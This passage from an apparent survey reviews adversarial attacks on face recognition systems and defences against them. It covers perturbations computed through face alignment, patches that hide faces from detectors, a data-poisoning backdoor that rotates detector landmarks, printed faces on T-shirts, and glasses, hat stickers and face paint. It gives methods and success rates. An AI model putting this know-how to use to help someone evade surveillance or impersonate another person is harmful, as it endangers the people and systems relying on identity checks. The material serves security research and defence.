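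The small loss from removing the surroundings also depends on the pictures. The crop covered 61% of each portrait on average. The allocation attack had already put 97% of its perturbation energy (the sum of the squared changes) in that area, compared with 62% for MIM. In the earlier example of a 300-pixel face in a 1,600×1,200 photograph, the face covers less than 5% of the picture, so an attack that spread its changes evenly would lose far more.

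Resampling can ruin a perturbation. Along one row of pixels, shrinking the full portrait from 256 pixels to 112 samples it about every 2.29 pixels. The aligned crop covers about 199 pixels of the portrait, so shrinking it to 112 samples about every 1.78 pixels. This makes the face about 1.28 times larger in the crop than in the shrunken full portrait.

Now suppose the perturbation is a wave that rises and falls by 8 brightness levels and repeats every 4.57 pixels, which is two readings of the whole portrait. Leaving out the blending of neighbouring pixels, the first nine readings are:

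| Front end | Perturbation at each reading |
|---|---|
| Whole portrait | +8, −8, +8, −8, +8, −8, +8, −8, +8 |
| Aligned crop | +8.0, −6.1, +1.4, +4.0, −7.5, +7.5, −4.0, −1.4, +6.1 |
| Whole portrait, moved by half a reading | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If a model multiplies these readings by +1, −1, +1 and so on, then adds them up, the perturbation shifts its output by 72 on the whole portrait but by zero on the aligned crop and the moved portrait. A broad patch that adds 8 levels over 20 pixels survives much better, producing about nine readings of +8 on the whole portrait and eleven on the crop.

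Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the sampling points by half an output pixel without changing the scale or the crop. MIM's success rate on IR152 fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. The allocation attack, which relies on broader patterns, lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any model.

Changing the scale of the face weakened the allocation attack. On IR152, it succeeded 95.3% of the time when the face was the size the attack was designed for, 71.0% at 1.28 times that size and 52.3% at 1.47 times. MIM did not recover even at the intended size, because the sampling points had still moved.

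Tests on whole photographs can therefore make an attack appear to transfer well between models only because the models sample the picture at the same points. FaceNet takes 160×160-pixel inputs, while the other three standard models take 112×112. When the researchers made FaceNet use the same sampling points as the others, MIM's loss on FaceNet grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. The main MIM result has a related weakness because the attack preprocessed images incorrectly for FaceNet. With the correct preprocessing, MIM lost 36% of its measured protection instead of 56%.

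TIP-IM is a good test of this explanation. Its developers computed the perturbation on aligned crops and pasted it back into the photograph, so Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted, before running their test, that it would do worse when the model received the whole picture. It succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole portraits and 42.9% of the time on aligned crops. The usual test on whole portraits had therefore underrated TIP-IM, the only surveyed method whose developers had tested it on aligned faces.

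### Thresholds from a different front end

Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, one for each standard model. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these thresholds to code from July 2021 but found no paper explaining how they were calculated. The team then used 500 unaltered FFHQ portraits to check how often the thresholds accept pairs of different people. The intended rate was 1%.

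| Model | Inherited threshold | 1% threshold, aligned crop | 1% threshold, whole portrait | False accepts, aligned crop | False accepts, whole portrait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The thresholds suit aligned crops fairly well but are too low for whole portraits, where similar backgrounds and framing raise the similarity scores between strangers. FFHQ doesn't label images with names, so the researchers repeated the test on CelebA-HQ with one picture per named person. On that dataset, the inherited thresholds wrongly matched 1.5–8.9% of pairs of strangers on whole portraits and 0.5–2.0% on crops.

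A similarity threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder. Correcting the threshold increased MIM's measured dodging loss from 19.3 to 30.5 points. On whole portraits, it also reduced the impersonation success rates of two makeup attacks, AMT-GAN from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM from 31.6% to 14.7%.

Both makeup attacks had also appeared less successful after alignment under the old thresholds. With the corrected thresholds, AMT-GAN's change was too small to distinguish from zero, and DiffAM's success rate rose by 8.1 points. The evidence that a realistic front end weakens attacks therefore applies to dodging. The evidence on impersonation is thin because it comes from two attacks and the researchers' version of DiffAM was much weaker than the published one. They measured a 31.6% success rate at the old thresholds, while DiffAM's developers had reported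 75.8%.

### Computing the attack through the alignment

An attacker can include the face recognition system's preprocessing when computing the perturbation. Cherepanova and colleagues did this for LowKey in 2021, with detection, alignment and resizing to 112×112 pixels. Parlayıcı and colleagues later applied the idea to MIM and their allocation attack. If A is the operation that rotates, scales and crops the face, the attack uses the gradient of f(A(x′)) instead of f(resize(x′)). Backpropagating through A gives a change for each pixel of the original photograph.

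The attack doesn't compute gradients through the detector. It randomly shifts the landmarks by a pixel or two at each step to allow for detection errors. It also uses the whole photograph instead of the aligned crop in about half the steps, so that the result works with either front end.

The researchers tested the new versions on the four standard models, three newer models that were not used to compute the attacks, and two commercial services. The table shows dodging success. The models' results are for aligned crops, and the services used their own front ends.

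| System | MIM, ordinary | MIM, through alignment | Allocation, ordinary | Allocation, through alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard models | 24.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| Three newer models | 1.9% | 47.3% | 35.1% | 83.9% |
| Face++ | 13.1% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 8.0% | 54.0% | 18.0% | 74.0% |

On the newer models, the ordinary attacks succeeded much less often on crops than on whole portraits, where MIM had succeeded 40.9% of the time and the allocation attack 75.5%. Including the alignment step when computing the attacks recovered most of this loss, although the results varied. On the largest of the three newer models, both attacks still succeeded about 13 percentage points less often on crops than on whole portraits.

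On the standard models, full alignment improved the allocation attack by 12.2 points. Varying only the scale during the attack, to prepare for faces of different sizes, improved it by 6.2 points, and using the actual landmarks added the rest. The gains were similar when the system used RetinaFace, although the researchers had computed the attacks with landmarks from MTCNN.

The commercial tests were small, with about 100 photographs for each service. Ordinary MIM succeeded 13.1% of the time on Face++, close to its 13.0% on aligned crops in the laboratory and far below its 72.0% on whole portraits. The match was less close for the ordinary allocation attack, which succeeded 72.0% of the time on aligned crops in the laboratory and 61.6% on Face++.

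The Rekognition figures depend heavily on the threshold. The table uses a threshold of 80, the score Amazon's documentation gives for a match. None of the 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10, so they couldn't be used to find a threshold with a false-accept rate of 1%. Between thresholds of 10 and 90, the success rate ranged from 9% to 65% for MIM computed through alignment and from 0% to 13% for ordinary MIM. MIM computed through alignment did better throughout that range, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

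### How the two sets of results fit together

The two papers seem to disagree about whether the detector and resizing matter, but they tested different things.

| | Croft and colleagues | Parlayıcı and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack computed on | One detector's crop | Whole portrait |
| System tested on | Another detector's crop | Aligned crop |
| Attacker's access to the tested model | Full | None |
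| False-accept rate | 5% | 1% |

Croft and colleagues compared resizing methods that differed only in how they blended pixels, and the system always shrank the same region to the same size. Parlayıcı and colleagues changed which region the system resized, which also changed the size of the face and the points where the system sampled the image. An attack that survives a different blending method can still fail when the face appears 1.28 times larger.

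Parlayıcı and colleagues found that switching from MTCNN to RetinaFace hardly changed attack success, with ordinary MIM succeeding 24.4% of the time with one and 25.2% with the other. They argue that alignment removes most of the difference between detectors because it moves every face to the same template. But the two detectors were also nearly interchangeable without alignment, since LowKey images made on MTCNN crops succeeded 99% of the time on RetinaFace crops. A stronger test would align faces with the detectors that caused the largest drops in success, such as Dlib and CenterFace.

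Moving the crop weakened LowKey and MIM when the attacker had fitted the perturbation to a particular crop, but it slightly helped attacks that the researchers had computed on whole portraits. *ARoFace* (2024) reports that poor alignment can make faces in low-quality pictures harder to recognise even without an attack.

The success rates also can't be compared because they were measured at different false-accept rates, and a looser threshold makes dodging harder. In a CelebA-HQ test by Parlayıcı and colleagues, ordinary MIM succeeded on 37.2% of aligned crops at a false-accept rate of 1% and on 20.5% at 5%.

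### Does cropping protect the system?

Cropping mainly defeats dodging attacks that were computed without accounting for it. The clearest evidence is a test by Parlayıcı and colleagues on the largest of the newer models, a 100-layer network. MIM succeeded on 6.0% of aligned crops when it was computed on whole portraits, and on 75.3% when it was computed only on aligned crops with the same budget and the same four standard models. Adding one newer model to those four raised the 75.3% to 92.0%.

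An attacker who doesn't know the front end is at a disadvantage. The version of the attack that alternated between whole portraits and aligned crops reached 60.3% on the crops, 15 points less than the version that prepared for crops alone. It did better on whole portraits, at 70.7% compared with 51.7%. People who cloak their photographs are at the same disadvantage. But an operator can't rely on attackers not knowing the front end, because many systems use the same published landmark template and the attack still works when the detector is different.

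These experiments do not show that a face recognition system is more robust than a whole-image classifier. The whole-portrait tests gave a face model a kind of input it had not been trained to handle, so its poor resistance there is little evidence about a classifier trained on complete photographs.

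## Attacks on face detection, and checks that use the rest of the image

In Croft and colleagues' tests, perturbations moved the crop by accident, but an attacker can also target the face detector deliberately. A system that crops its photographs therefore has one more network to protect than a whole-image classifier, which has no face detector.

An attack can stop the detector from finding a face, so the recognition model never runs. It can shift the bounding box or the landmarks, so the model receives a badly aligned crop. It can also present a false face alongside the real one, which the system may crop instead.

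Someone avoiding surveillance succeeds if any step of face recognition fails. If a pattern hides the face from the detector half the time and prevents a match in half of the remaining cases, the wearer escapes 75% of the time. An impostor needs every step to work, because a gate stays shut when the detector finds no face. If a disguise leaves the face detectable half the time, and a detected face matches the victim half the time, the impostor gets through 25% of the time.

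### Hiding a face from the detector

Early face detectors relied on simple patterns of light and dark. The Viola–Jones detector of 2001 compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in an image, such as one covering the eyes and one covering the paler cheeks below them. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a form of camouflage that broke up these patterns with blocks of make-up and hair falling across the face.

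Modern detectors learn from large collections of photographs, including many of partly covered faces, and arbitrary patterns no longer work well against them. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) stuck ten kinds of random pattern on people's cheeks, and none reliably hid the face. They didn't test Harvey's designs, but the result suggests an attacker now has to compute the pattern.

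Ma and colleagues did this with attention maps from three public detectors, MTCNN, PyramidBox and Facebox. They combined the maps, adjusted the pattern over at least 2,000 steps to draw the detectors' attention away from the face, and printed it on an ordinary laser printer. This is a transfer attack, so the attacker doesn't need access to the detector in use.

Seventeen people took part in the tests, which covered four smartphones, a laptop, two phone apps and a surveillance camera that also measured temperature. The payment app Alipay prompted a person with a bare face to blink. With random patches, it prompted the person to adjust the angle of their face, and with the computed patches it reported no face. Going undetected would help someone trying to avoid a camera, but not an impostor.

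The researchers show example pictures of the phone and app results. They give success rates for two research detectors, Light-DSFD and Yoloface, which they tested on 200 photographs at each of three distances. The attack's success rate reached 97.5% at 60 centimetres.

They also measured how much the patches lowered the confidence scores of six newer detectors, including RetinaFace. The patches worked on most of them, although two were somewhat resistant in good light. In good light, all six detectors gave the patched faces higher scores at 90 centimetres than at 60, probably because the camera captured less of the pattern. Many surveillance cameras are several metres away, so these tests don't show that the patches would work at that distance.

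People who post photographs can alter the pixels directly. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) describes invisible perturbations meant to spoil the automatic collection of faces for deepfakes. They disrupt five mainstream face detectors. The same idea could serve as cloaking, since a system can't store a face that its detector misses. But a collector could try another detector or mark the face by hand.

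### Displacing the crop

In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) moved the landmarks by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern triggers. Unlike in the attacks described so far, the attacker has to tamper with the detector's training data, but afterwards doesn't need to compute a new perturbation for each picture.

The researchers trained detectors based on RetinaFace. In 5% of the training pictures, they added a small blue square to each face and rotated the face's landmarks by 30 degrees. When they added the square to new pictures, about 99% of the predicted sets of landmarks were closer to the rotated positions than to the true ones. The detectors' accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the backdoor. With only 1% of the training pictures altered, the attack failed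 in almost every setting.

Alignment does not protect against this. It reduces the effect of an error in one landmark, but if all five landmarks rotate together by 30 degrees, the crop is tilted by the same amount.

The tilted crops also affected a second network, meant to reject false faces. It wrongly accepted 97.6% of them when the trigger was a faint striped pattern, and about 35% when it was the blue square. The researchers also printed triggers on paper and held them up to a camera. The landmarks flickered between the correct and rotated positions, so this attack is less reliable with a physical trigger. A related backdoor, which makes the detector report a face where there is only a printed pattern, worked consistently.

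Le Roux and colleagues suggest comparing the landmarks with those from a separately trained detector such as Dlib. They also suggest simple rules, such as requiring the eyes to be above the nose and the mouth below it. This rule would catch an attack that swaps an eye with a corner of the mouth. It would miss the 30-degree rotation, because an upright face with the proportions of the ArcFace template still has both eyes above the nose and both mouth corners below it after that rotation.

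### Fooling the detector and the recognition model together

A disguise that works on the recognition model may cover so much of the face that the detector rejects it. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, therefore computed patterns for spectacle frames against both networks at once. For impersonation, their attack minimises

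α · L_detect + ‖f(x′) − f(r)‖,

where the second term is the distance between the embeddings and α balances the two goals. L_detect grows when the detector becomes less confident at places where it had found a face in the original photograph. For dodging, the second term changes sign. If the attacker also wants to hide from the detector, L_detect rewards lower confidence instead.

The detector was MTCNN, and the attack used only the first of its three networks. The table shows the average face probability output by this network. The ranges cover the five people in the experiment.

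| Goal | Frames | No frames | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate and stay detectable | Large | 0.78–0.93 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Dodge and stay detectable | Large | 0.71–0.89 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Dodge and hide from the detector | Thin | 0.74–0.87 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.39–0.55 |

Large frames with a random pattern made the face undetectable. The computed pattern made it detectable again, and usually raised the network's confidence above its level for the bare face. The attack always succeeded against the whole system, except that impersonation worked only 67% of the time for one of the five people.

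When Singh and colleagues attacked only one component, they always fooled that component but fooled the other less than half the time. They conclude that such attacks succeed less than half the time overall. That is a fair measure for impersonation, or for dodging a system that raises an alarm when it finds no face. Ordinary surveillance has no such alarm, as they point out, so a dodger there can succeed by fooling either component, which the single-component attacks always did.

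The attacker in this experiment had full access to both networks. The frames were digital, with no limit on their colours, and only five photographs of each person were used. The experiment shows that one pattern can produce the output the attacker wants from both networks, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often that would happen with real glasses.

### A false face on a T-shirt

An attacker can exploit face detection without computing a perturbation. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera a false face, such as a print, a screen or a mask. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues printed 100 computer-generated faces on white T-shirts. Eight people wore the shirts in front of a plain wall, with at least two people wearing each shirt. Each wearer held eight poses in each shirt, which produced 1,608 attack images.

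In all eight poses, the three detectors together found more than 99% of the printed faces on average. Whether they also found the wearer's real face depended on the pose:

| Pose | Face | Dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | Real | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Printed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wearing a medical mask | Real | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |
| | Printed | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
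| Hands over the face | Real | 0.5% | 10.4% | 11.9% |
| | Printed | 98.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Wearing a medical mask hardly helped the attack, but covering the face with both hands usually left the printed face on the shirt as the only one detected. If the detector finds both faces, the result depends on how the system handles them. A system that rejects pictures with two faces would stop the attack. One that takes the largest face could choose the shirt if the printed face is bigger than the wearer's. Choosing by the detector's confidence wouldn't help much, because MTCNN and RetinaFace gave the real and printed faces practically the same average scores.

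The researchers then cropped the printed faces and compared them with stored pictures, using thresholds with a false-accept rate of 0.1%. When the stored picture was the same one printed on the shirt, as it would be if the photograph came from a stolen passport, ArcFace matched 98.9% of the crops and a commercial system matched 99.6%. With other pictures of the same generated person, the rates were 92.7% and 96.7%. These were computer-made variations in age, pose, expression and lighting, so real photographs taken years apart might match less often.

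These match rates assume that the system has already chosen the face printed on the shirt. With hands over the real face, RetinaFace detected the printed face every time and the real one 11.9% of the time, so it detected only the printed face in about 88% of attempts. Multiplying this by ArcFace's 92.7% match rate gives an overall success rate of roughly 82% with an unfamiliar stored picture. The estimate is rough because the match rate is an average over all eight poses.

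A guard would probably notice a traveller covering their face with both hands. But Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* that the shirt is easier to conceal than a mask or a sheet of paper, because the attacker can wear it under a jacket and open the jacket just before the check.

### Comparing the face with the body

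Programs that detect presentation attacks usually analyze only the face crop. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues tested two that had been trained on other kinds of attack, such as masks and screens, and found equal error rates of 24–26%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of genuine faces rejected. Using depth measurements gave a lower rate of 16%, because a shirt has less relief than a real face. Combining them with a program that detects unusual images reduced the rate to 12.5%, which would still be too high for a busy border gate.

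The 2026 follow-up uses information that the crop removes. A real face normally sits near the top of a person's body, whereas a printed face sits on the chest. The check runs RetinaFace to find faces and YOLOv7, a general object detector, to find people. It then scores the vertical distance between the top edge of the lowest face and the top edge of the highest person. Because it uses the lowest face, it works whether or not the wearer's real face is visible.

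Suppose the score is this distance divided by the picture's height, and the picture is 720 pixels tall. For an ordinary traveller whose body starts 100 pixels from the top and whose face box starts at 130, the score is 30/720, or about 0.04. If the face is on a T-shirt and its box starts at 430, the score is 330/720, or about 0.46. On the T-shirt images, the best thresholds were around 0.3 to 0.4.

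The check perfectly separated the attacks from 152 genuine images, which the researchers had added to the collection for this purpose. However, the genuine images show only 19 people, photographed in the same setting and poses as the attacks, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same images on which they measured performance. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, finding no false alarms in 152 independent images would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. Images of the same person are not independent, and counting each person only once raises this limit to about 15%.

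Some pictures also get no score, because the check has to detect at least one face and one person. The genuine images used the same eight poses as the attacks, so about one in eight should show somebody with their hands over their face, and RetinaFace usually misses faces covered this way. A real gate could take another picture, but it must not let a traveller through when the check returns no score.

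The check assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable in a border gate that admits travellers one at a time. At an open entrance, it would sometimes report an attack wrongly. If a child's face starts at 380 pixels and the head of an adult behind starts at 80, the score is 300/720, or 0.42, and the check reports an attack. The check also can't detect a print held in front of the attacker's own face, because the printed face is where a real one would be. Ibsen and colleagues recommend using it with programs that examine the crop.

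An attacker who knows about the check could target the person detector. In the T-shirt example, moving the top of the person's box from 100 to 300 pixels would reduce the score to 130/720, or 0.18, and the false face would pass. The T-shirts in the collection carried ordinary portraits, so the check's perfect score does not measure its resistance to this kind of attack.

Research on clothing that hides people from detectors suggests the danger is real. Ibsen and colleagues cite a patterned T-shirt that evaded the older YOLOv2 detector in 57% of physical tests. *PBCAT* (2025) describes later designs with repeating textures that work from several angles, and others that resemble ordinary camouflage cloth. It proposes training detectors on attacked images as a defence. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) presents an attack that targets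 where the detector places the box around a person as well as its confidence. Still, an impostor would have to fit such a pattern and a convincing portrait on the same clothes, and keep the portrait visible to the face detector.

### Detecting false faces with the background left in

A network can also learn which parts of the background reveal a false face. In *Myope Models*, Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso (2021) trained small networks to distinguish genuine faces from presentation attacks, once on face crops and once on whole video frames. Their main dataset, ROSE-Youtu, contains 3,350 videos of 20 people, with attacks that include printed photographs, laptop screens and paper masks.

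They trained on ten of the people and tested on the other ten. They also tested the networks on two other collections: NUAA, which contains printed photographs, and Replay-Attack, which contains both printed photographs and screens. The table shows equal error rates for a network that only learned to separate genuine from false and for one that also learned to name the kind of attack.

| Test collection | Genuine or false: crop | Genuine or false: whole frame | Also names the attack: crop | Also names the attack: whole frame |
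|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-Youtu | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| NUAA | 22.0% | 13.5% | 23.6% | 3.9% |
| Replay-Attack | 29.4% | 12.3% | 26.1% | 13.9% |

The results on ROSE-Youtu alone would be hard to interpret because the networks could have learned the conditions of the recording sessions, as with Shamir's patches of blank wall. For example, the attacks might have taken place in a different corner of the room.

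The other two collections help to separate these explanations because different researchers made them with different people and cameras. Neto and colleagues also tested two variants of their networks that were meant to ignore irrelevant details. Including the background reduced the error by between a quarter and five sixths in all eight comparisons across collections. The networks must therefore have learned something about backgrounds that holds beyond ROSE-Youtu.

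But much of what the networks learned did not carry over to other collections. For the network that named the attacks, the error with background included rose from 0.2% on ROSE-Youtu to 3.9% and 13.9% on the other two. An operator who relied on the 0.2% figure would greatly overestimate how well the network would work in a new place.

The researchers also produced heat maps of the regions that affected the network's decisions. For a screen, the network used reflections around the face, and for a printed photograph, it used the pin that held the picture up. For a paper mask, it concentrated on the mask, with or without the background. Reflections can reveal a screen almost anywhere, but the pin was a product of how the researchers staged the attack, and a real attacker could just hold the photograph. The maps cover only a few example pictures, so they can't show how much of the improvement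 came from each cue.

Even with the background, attacks that were absent from training were harder to detect. When the researchers left one of the two laptop screens out of training, the network's error on it was 7.6%, which they attribute to the screen's high resolution. The error was 3.3% for the other screen and below 2% for prints and paper masks.

The face is also smaller in the whole frame than in the crop, so a more informative test would keep the face at the same scale and swap the backgrounds of genuine and fake faces. If the network's output followed the background, the network would have learned the recording conditions. Another test would cover the whole presentation, including the edges of the screen or print, and run the network on what remains.

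### When the extra pixels are worth the risk

If a network classifies the whole frame as "genuine" or "false", an attacker can use clothes or the background to attack it, even though cropping had made them irrelevant. The body-position check has a smaller attack surface, because an attacker can affect its score only through the boxes that two detectors draw.

How much this matters depends on how the system uses the result of the context check. A suitable background can make up for a poor match if the system adds the two scores, but not if it requires a match and then uses context only to reject suspicious pictures. In the second case, an impostor has to fool the recognition model and pass the context check with the same picture. Such a check can therefore only make impersonation harder, provided the operator doesn't relax the match threshold because of it.

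In dodging attacks, however, every additional reason to reject a picture gives the attacker another way to avoid a match. Extra checks also wrongly reject more genuine users. If the face comparison and a context check at a border gate each wrongly reject 2% of travellers, independently of each other, nearly 4% will need help from an officer.

Checking the rest of the image is most worthwhile where the operator controls the surroundings. At a border gate, the operator chooses the wall, the lighting and the distance to the camera, and can make sure only one person is in view. The attacker can change only what they wear or carry. An attacker logging in to a bank from home chooses the room and the lighting, and can move a screen close enough to the camera to keep the screen's edges out of the picture.

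## Physical attacks worn on or near the face

An attacker in front of a camera can't edit the image it captures, but they can wear glasses, a hat, stickers, make-up or a mask. The item must appear inside the face crop to change the embedding directly, because the recognition model receives only the crop. A portrait on a T-shirt is normally outside the wearer's face crop, so it can reach the model only if the detector crops it as a second face.

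The usual ArcFace crop includes glasses, cheek stickers, and the front of a hat pulled down low. It leaves out a necklace or the top of a tall hat, both of which a whole-image classifier would process.

### What a worn pattern has to survive

Most digital attacks add noise too faint to survive printing. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face classifier by changing a face's pixels by an average of 1.7 brightness levels. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 levels. They therefore made large changes to a small area, a pair of spectacle frames covering about 6.5% of the network's input.

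Even a bold pattern looks different from one video frame to the next. Lighting changes its colours, turning the head hides part of it, and stepping back shrinks it to fewer pixels. The front end also detects and aligns the face again in every frame, so the pattern lands on slightly different pixels of the crop. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' digital tests, a half-pixel shift ruined an attack that relied on fine detail.

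### Computing one pattern for many conditions

Let x be a photograph of the wearer, p the pattern, and M a grid with ones where the item covers the picture and zeros elsewhere. The altered photograph is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p.

There is no perturbation budget ε here, because the mask M limits where the picture changes and the printer or paint limits the colours.

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on the next, so attackers average over many simulated conditions. Write t(x, p) for a photograph in which the program has placed the item on the face and then randomly varied its position, its bend or the lighting. If A is the front end and f the recognition model, the attacker looks for the p that minimises

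E[ L( f(A(t(x, p))), f(r) ) ] + λ · TV(p).

E is the average over photographs x and conditions t, which researchers call "expectation over transformation". For dodging, L is the cosine similarity to the wearer's stored photograph r. For impersonation, L is the distance to the victim's photograph, which becomes r.

Suppose one pattern lowers the similarity by 0.6 in the planned position and not at all in three other positions, while a second lowers it by 0.4 in all four. Optimizing the attack on one photograph, taken in the planned position, would favor the first pattern. Averaging over all four positions favors the second, because its average reduction is 0.4, compared with 0.15 for the first.

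The last term, total variation, adds up the jumps between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √[ (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ].

Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels favours broad patches of colour, which cameras capture more reliably and which survive resizing better. Sharif and colleagues also penalised colours their printer couldn't reproduce.

### Eyeglass frames against older classifiers

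Sharif and colleagues tested their frames on three of the paper's authors. They photographed each person 30 to 50 times per session, from a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. The wearers kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

The targets were two closed-set classifiers built on VGG-Face, which ArcFace and similar models have since overtaken. One recognised 10 people and the other 143, and the attacker had full access to both. The table shows the share of photographs in which the attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the classifier's confidence also passed a threshold.

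| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In digital tests on these two networks, every impersonation with eyeglass frames succeeded. In the physical tests, the average success rate was 68%, or 54% with the threshold. These results are only roughly comparable because the digital tests used different attackers and victims, and six wearer–victim pairs are too few to give a reliable average. Even so, success in the physical tests varied greatly between pairs.

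Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues followed up in 2019 with *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, in which they trained a neural network to produce frames that resembled real designs. They report an average impersonation success rate of about 70%, compared with 31% for their earlier method. The targets were again older networks, VGG-Face and OpenFace.

### A sticker on a hat

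In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked a 100-layer ArcFace model, which compares embeddings instead of choosing from a fixed list of identities. They used a rectangular sticker on the front of a hat. The wearer pulled the hat down almost to the eyes, so the sticker appeared in the crop where the forehead would normally be. When they let the program move the sticker anywhere above the eyes, the sticker always moved down towards the eyes.

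Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, each with a sticker computed for their own face. The researchers reported similarities instead of success rates because the threshold for a match differs between systems. For nine of the ten, the sticker reduced the cosine similarity to their ordinary photograph to about 0.2 or less. The lowest ArcFace threshold the researchers cite is 0.328, so those nine would have escaped a match. Compared with wearing the same hat without the sticker, similarity fell by more than 0.5 for everyone except two children under ten, whose similarity was already lower in the plain hat.

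Komkov and Petiushko took further photographs for four of the ten, with the head tilted or turned and under three kinds of lighting. The stickers still worked, but less well, especially when the wearer leaned back and less of the sticker showed. They were also less effective against other recognition models. The researchers call this test set too small for firm conclusions.

### Stickers on the face

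*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) directly compares digital and physical success. Its system, FaceAdv, computes three small stickers to go near the brows, nose and mouth, and uses a three-dimensional model of the face to simulate how they will bend. The paper tests FaceAdv against ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with full access to each model. Each model had an extra layer that chose among known people, so the systems were closed-set even though the underlying networks were built for matching.

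Ten students sat 50 centimetres from a webcam. The researchers also tried their own version of the 2019 eyeglass frames. Each cell gives the digital success rate, then the physical one.

| Goal | Item | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | Stickers | 84% / 75% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Dodging | Frames | 87% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 93% / 63% |
| Impersonation | Stickers | 63% / 4% | 89% / 29% | 95% / 54% |
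| Impersonation | Frames | 15% / 0% | 71% / 0% | 26% / 0% |

Impersonation success fell far more than dodging success when the attacks were tried on real faces. The stickers' average impersonation rate fell from 82% to 29%, and the frames never got the wearer recognized as the chosen victim. The same frames had worked on VGG-Face in a preliminary test, so the strong early results probably depended heavily on that network. A better version of the frames might also have done better here.

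The physical attack rates rest on less data than the paper suggests. Shen and colleagues describe scoring about 1,100 video frames per model for dodging and 3,300 for impersonation. But every physical dodging rate in the table is a multiple of one eighth, and every impersonation rate is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, which would almost never happen if thousands of frames were scored separately. The rates seem to come from one verdict per attempt, for eight people and three victims. In that case, 75% means six people out of eight, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 97%.

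The stickers' success also depended on distance and head pose. Dodging ArcFace worked 88% of the time at 30 centimetres and 38% at 70 centimetres. Impersonation success on FaceNet fell from 54% to 17% when the wearer turned their head 20 degrees to one side. The tested distances are typical of phones and payment terminals, and a ceiling camera would capture much less of the stickers.

### Masks, projected light and face paint

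Later designs often cover more of the face or follow its shape. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including AT3D and ProjAttacker. AT3D, from 2023, is a textured, 3D-printed mask. Its designers optimized the few parameters of a standard 3D face model instead of individual pixels. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, this improved transfer to unknown models, and the mask could also evade checks for fake faces. ProjAttacker, from 2025, projects a computed mask onto the face as light, which requires a projector and controlled lighting. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an earlier light-projection trial with 50 people, which found both open-source and commercial systems vulnerable.

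A mask, unlike glasses, can look like the victim, so it may work as an ordinary presentation attack without any help from the computed texture. Only a comparison with a plain mask of the victim's face could show whether the texture contributes to the attack.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a simpler attack, stripes or chevrons painted on the face. They wanted one pattern that would help anyone evade recognition, whereas the hat stickers had to be computed for each wearer. They optimised patterns on four models and tested them on ten, including three transformers, a newer kind of network. Twenty volunteers posed for 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances.

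The researchers had first used an image generator to add the patterns to existing photographs. The table shows how often the models still recognised the person, averaged over all ten.

| Pattern | Simulated on photographs | Painted on volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88% | 95% |
| Computed stripes, limited colours | 69% | 83% |
| Computed chevrons, any colours | 26% | 80% |

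The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly overestimated their effect. Recognition rates also varied widely between models. With the painted chevrons, two FaceNet models recognised volunteers only 49% and 55% of the time, compared with 95% for a 100-layer residual network and 91–94% for the three transformers. The chevrons had been optimised on one of those transformers, so they usually failed even against the model used to design them.

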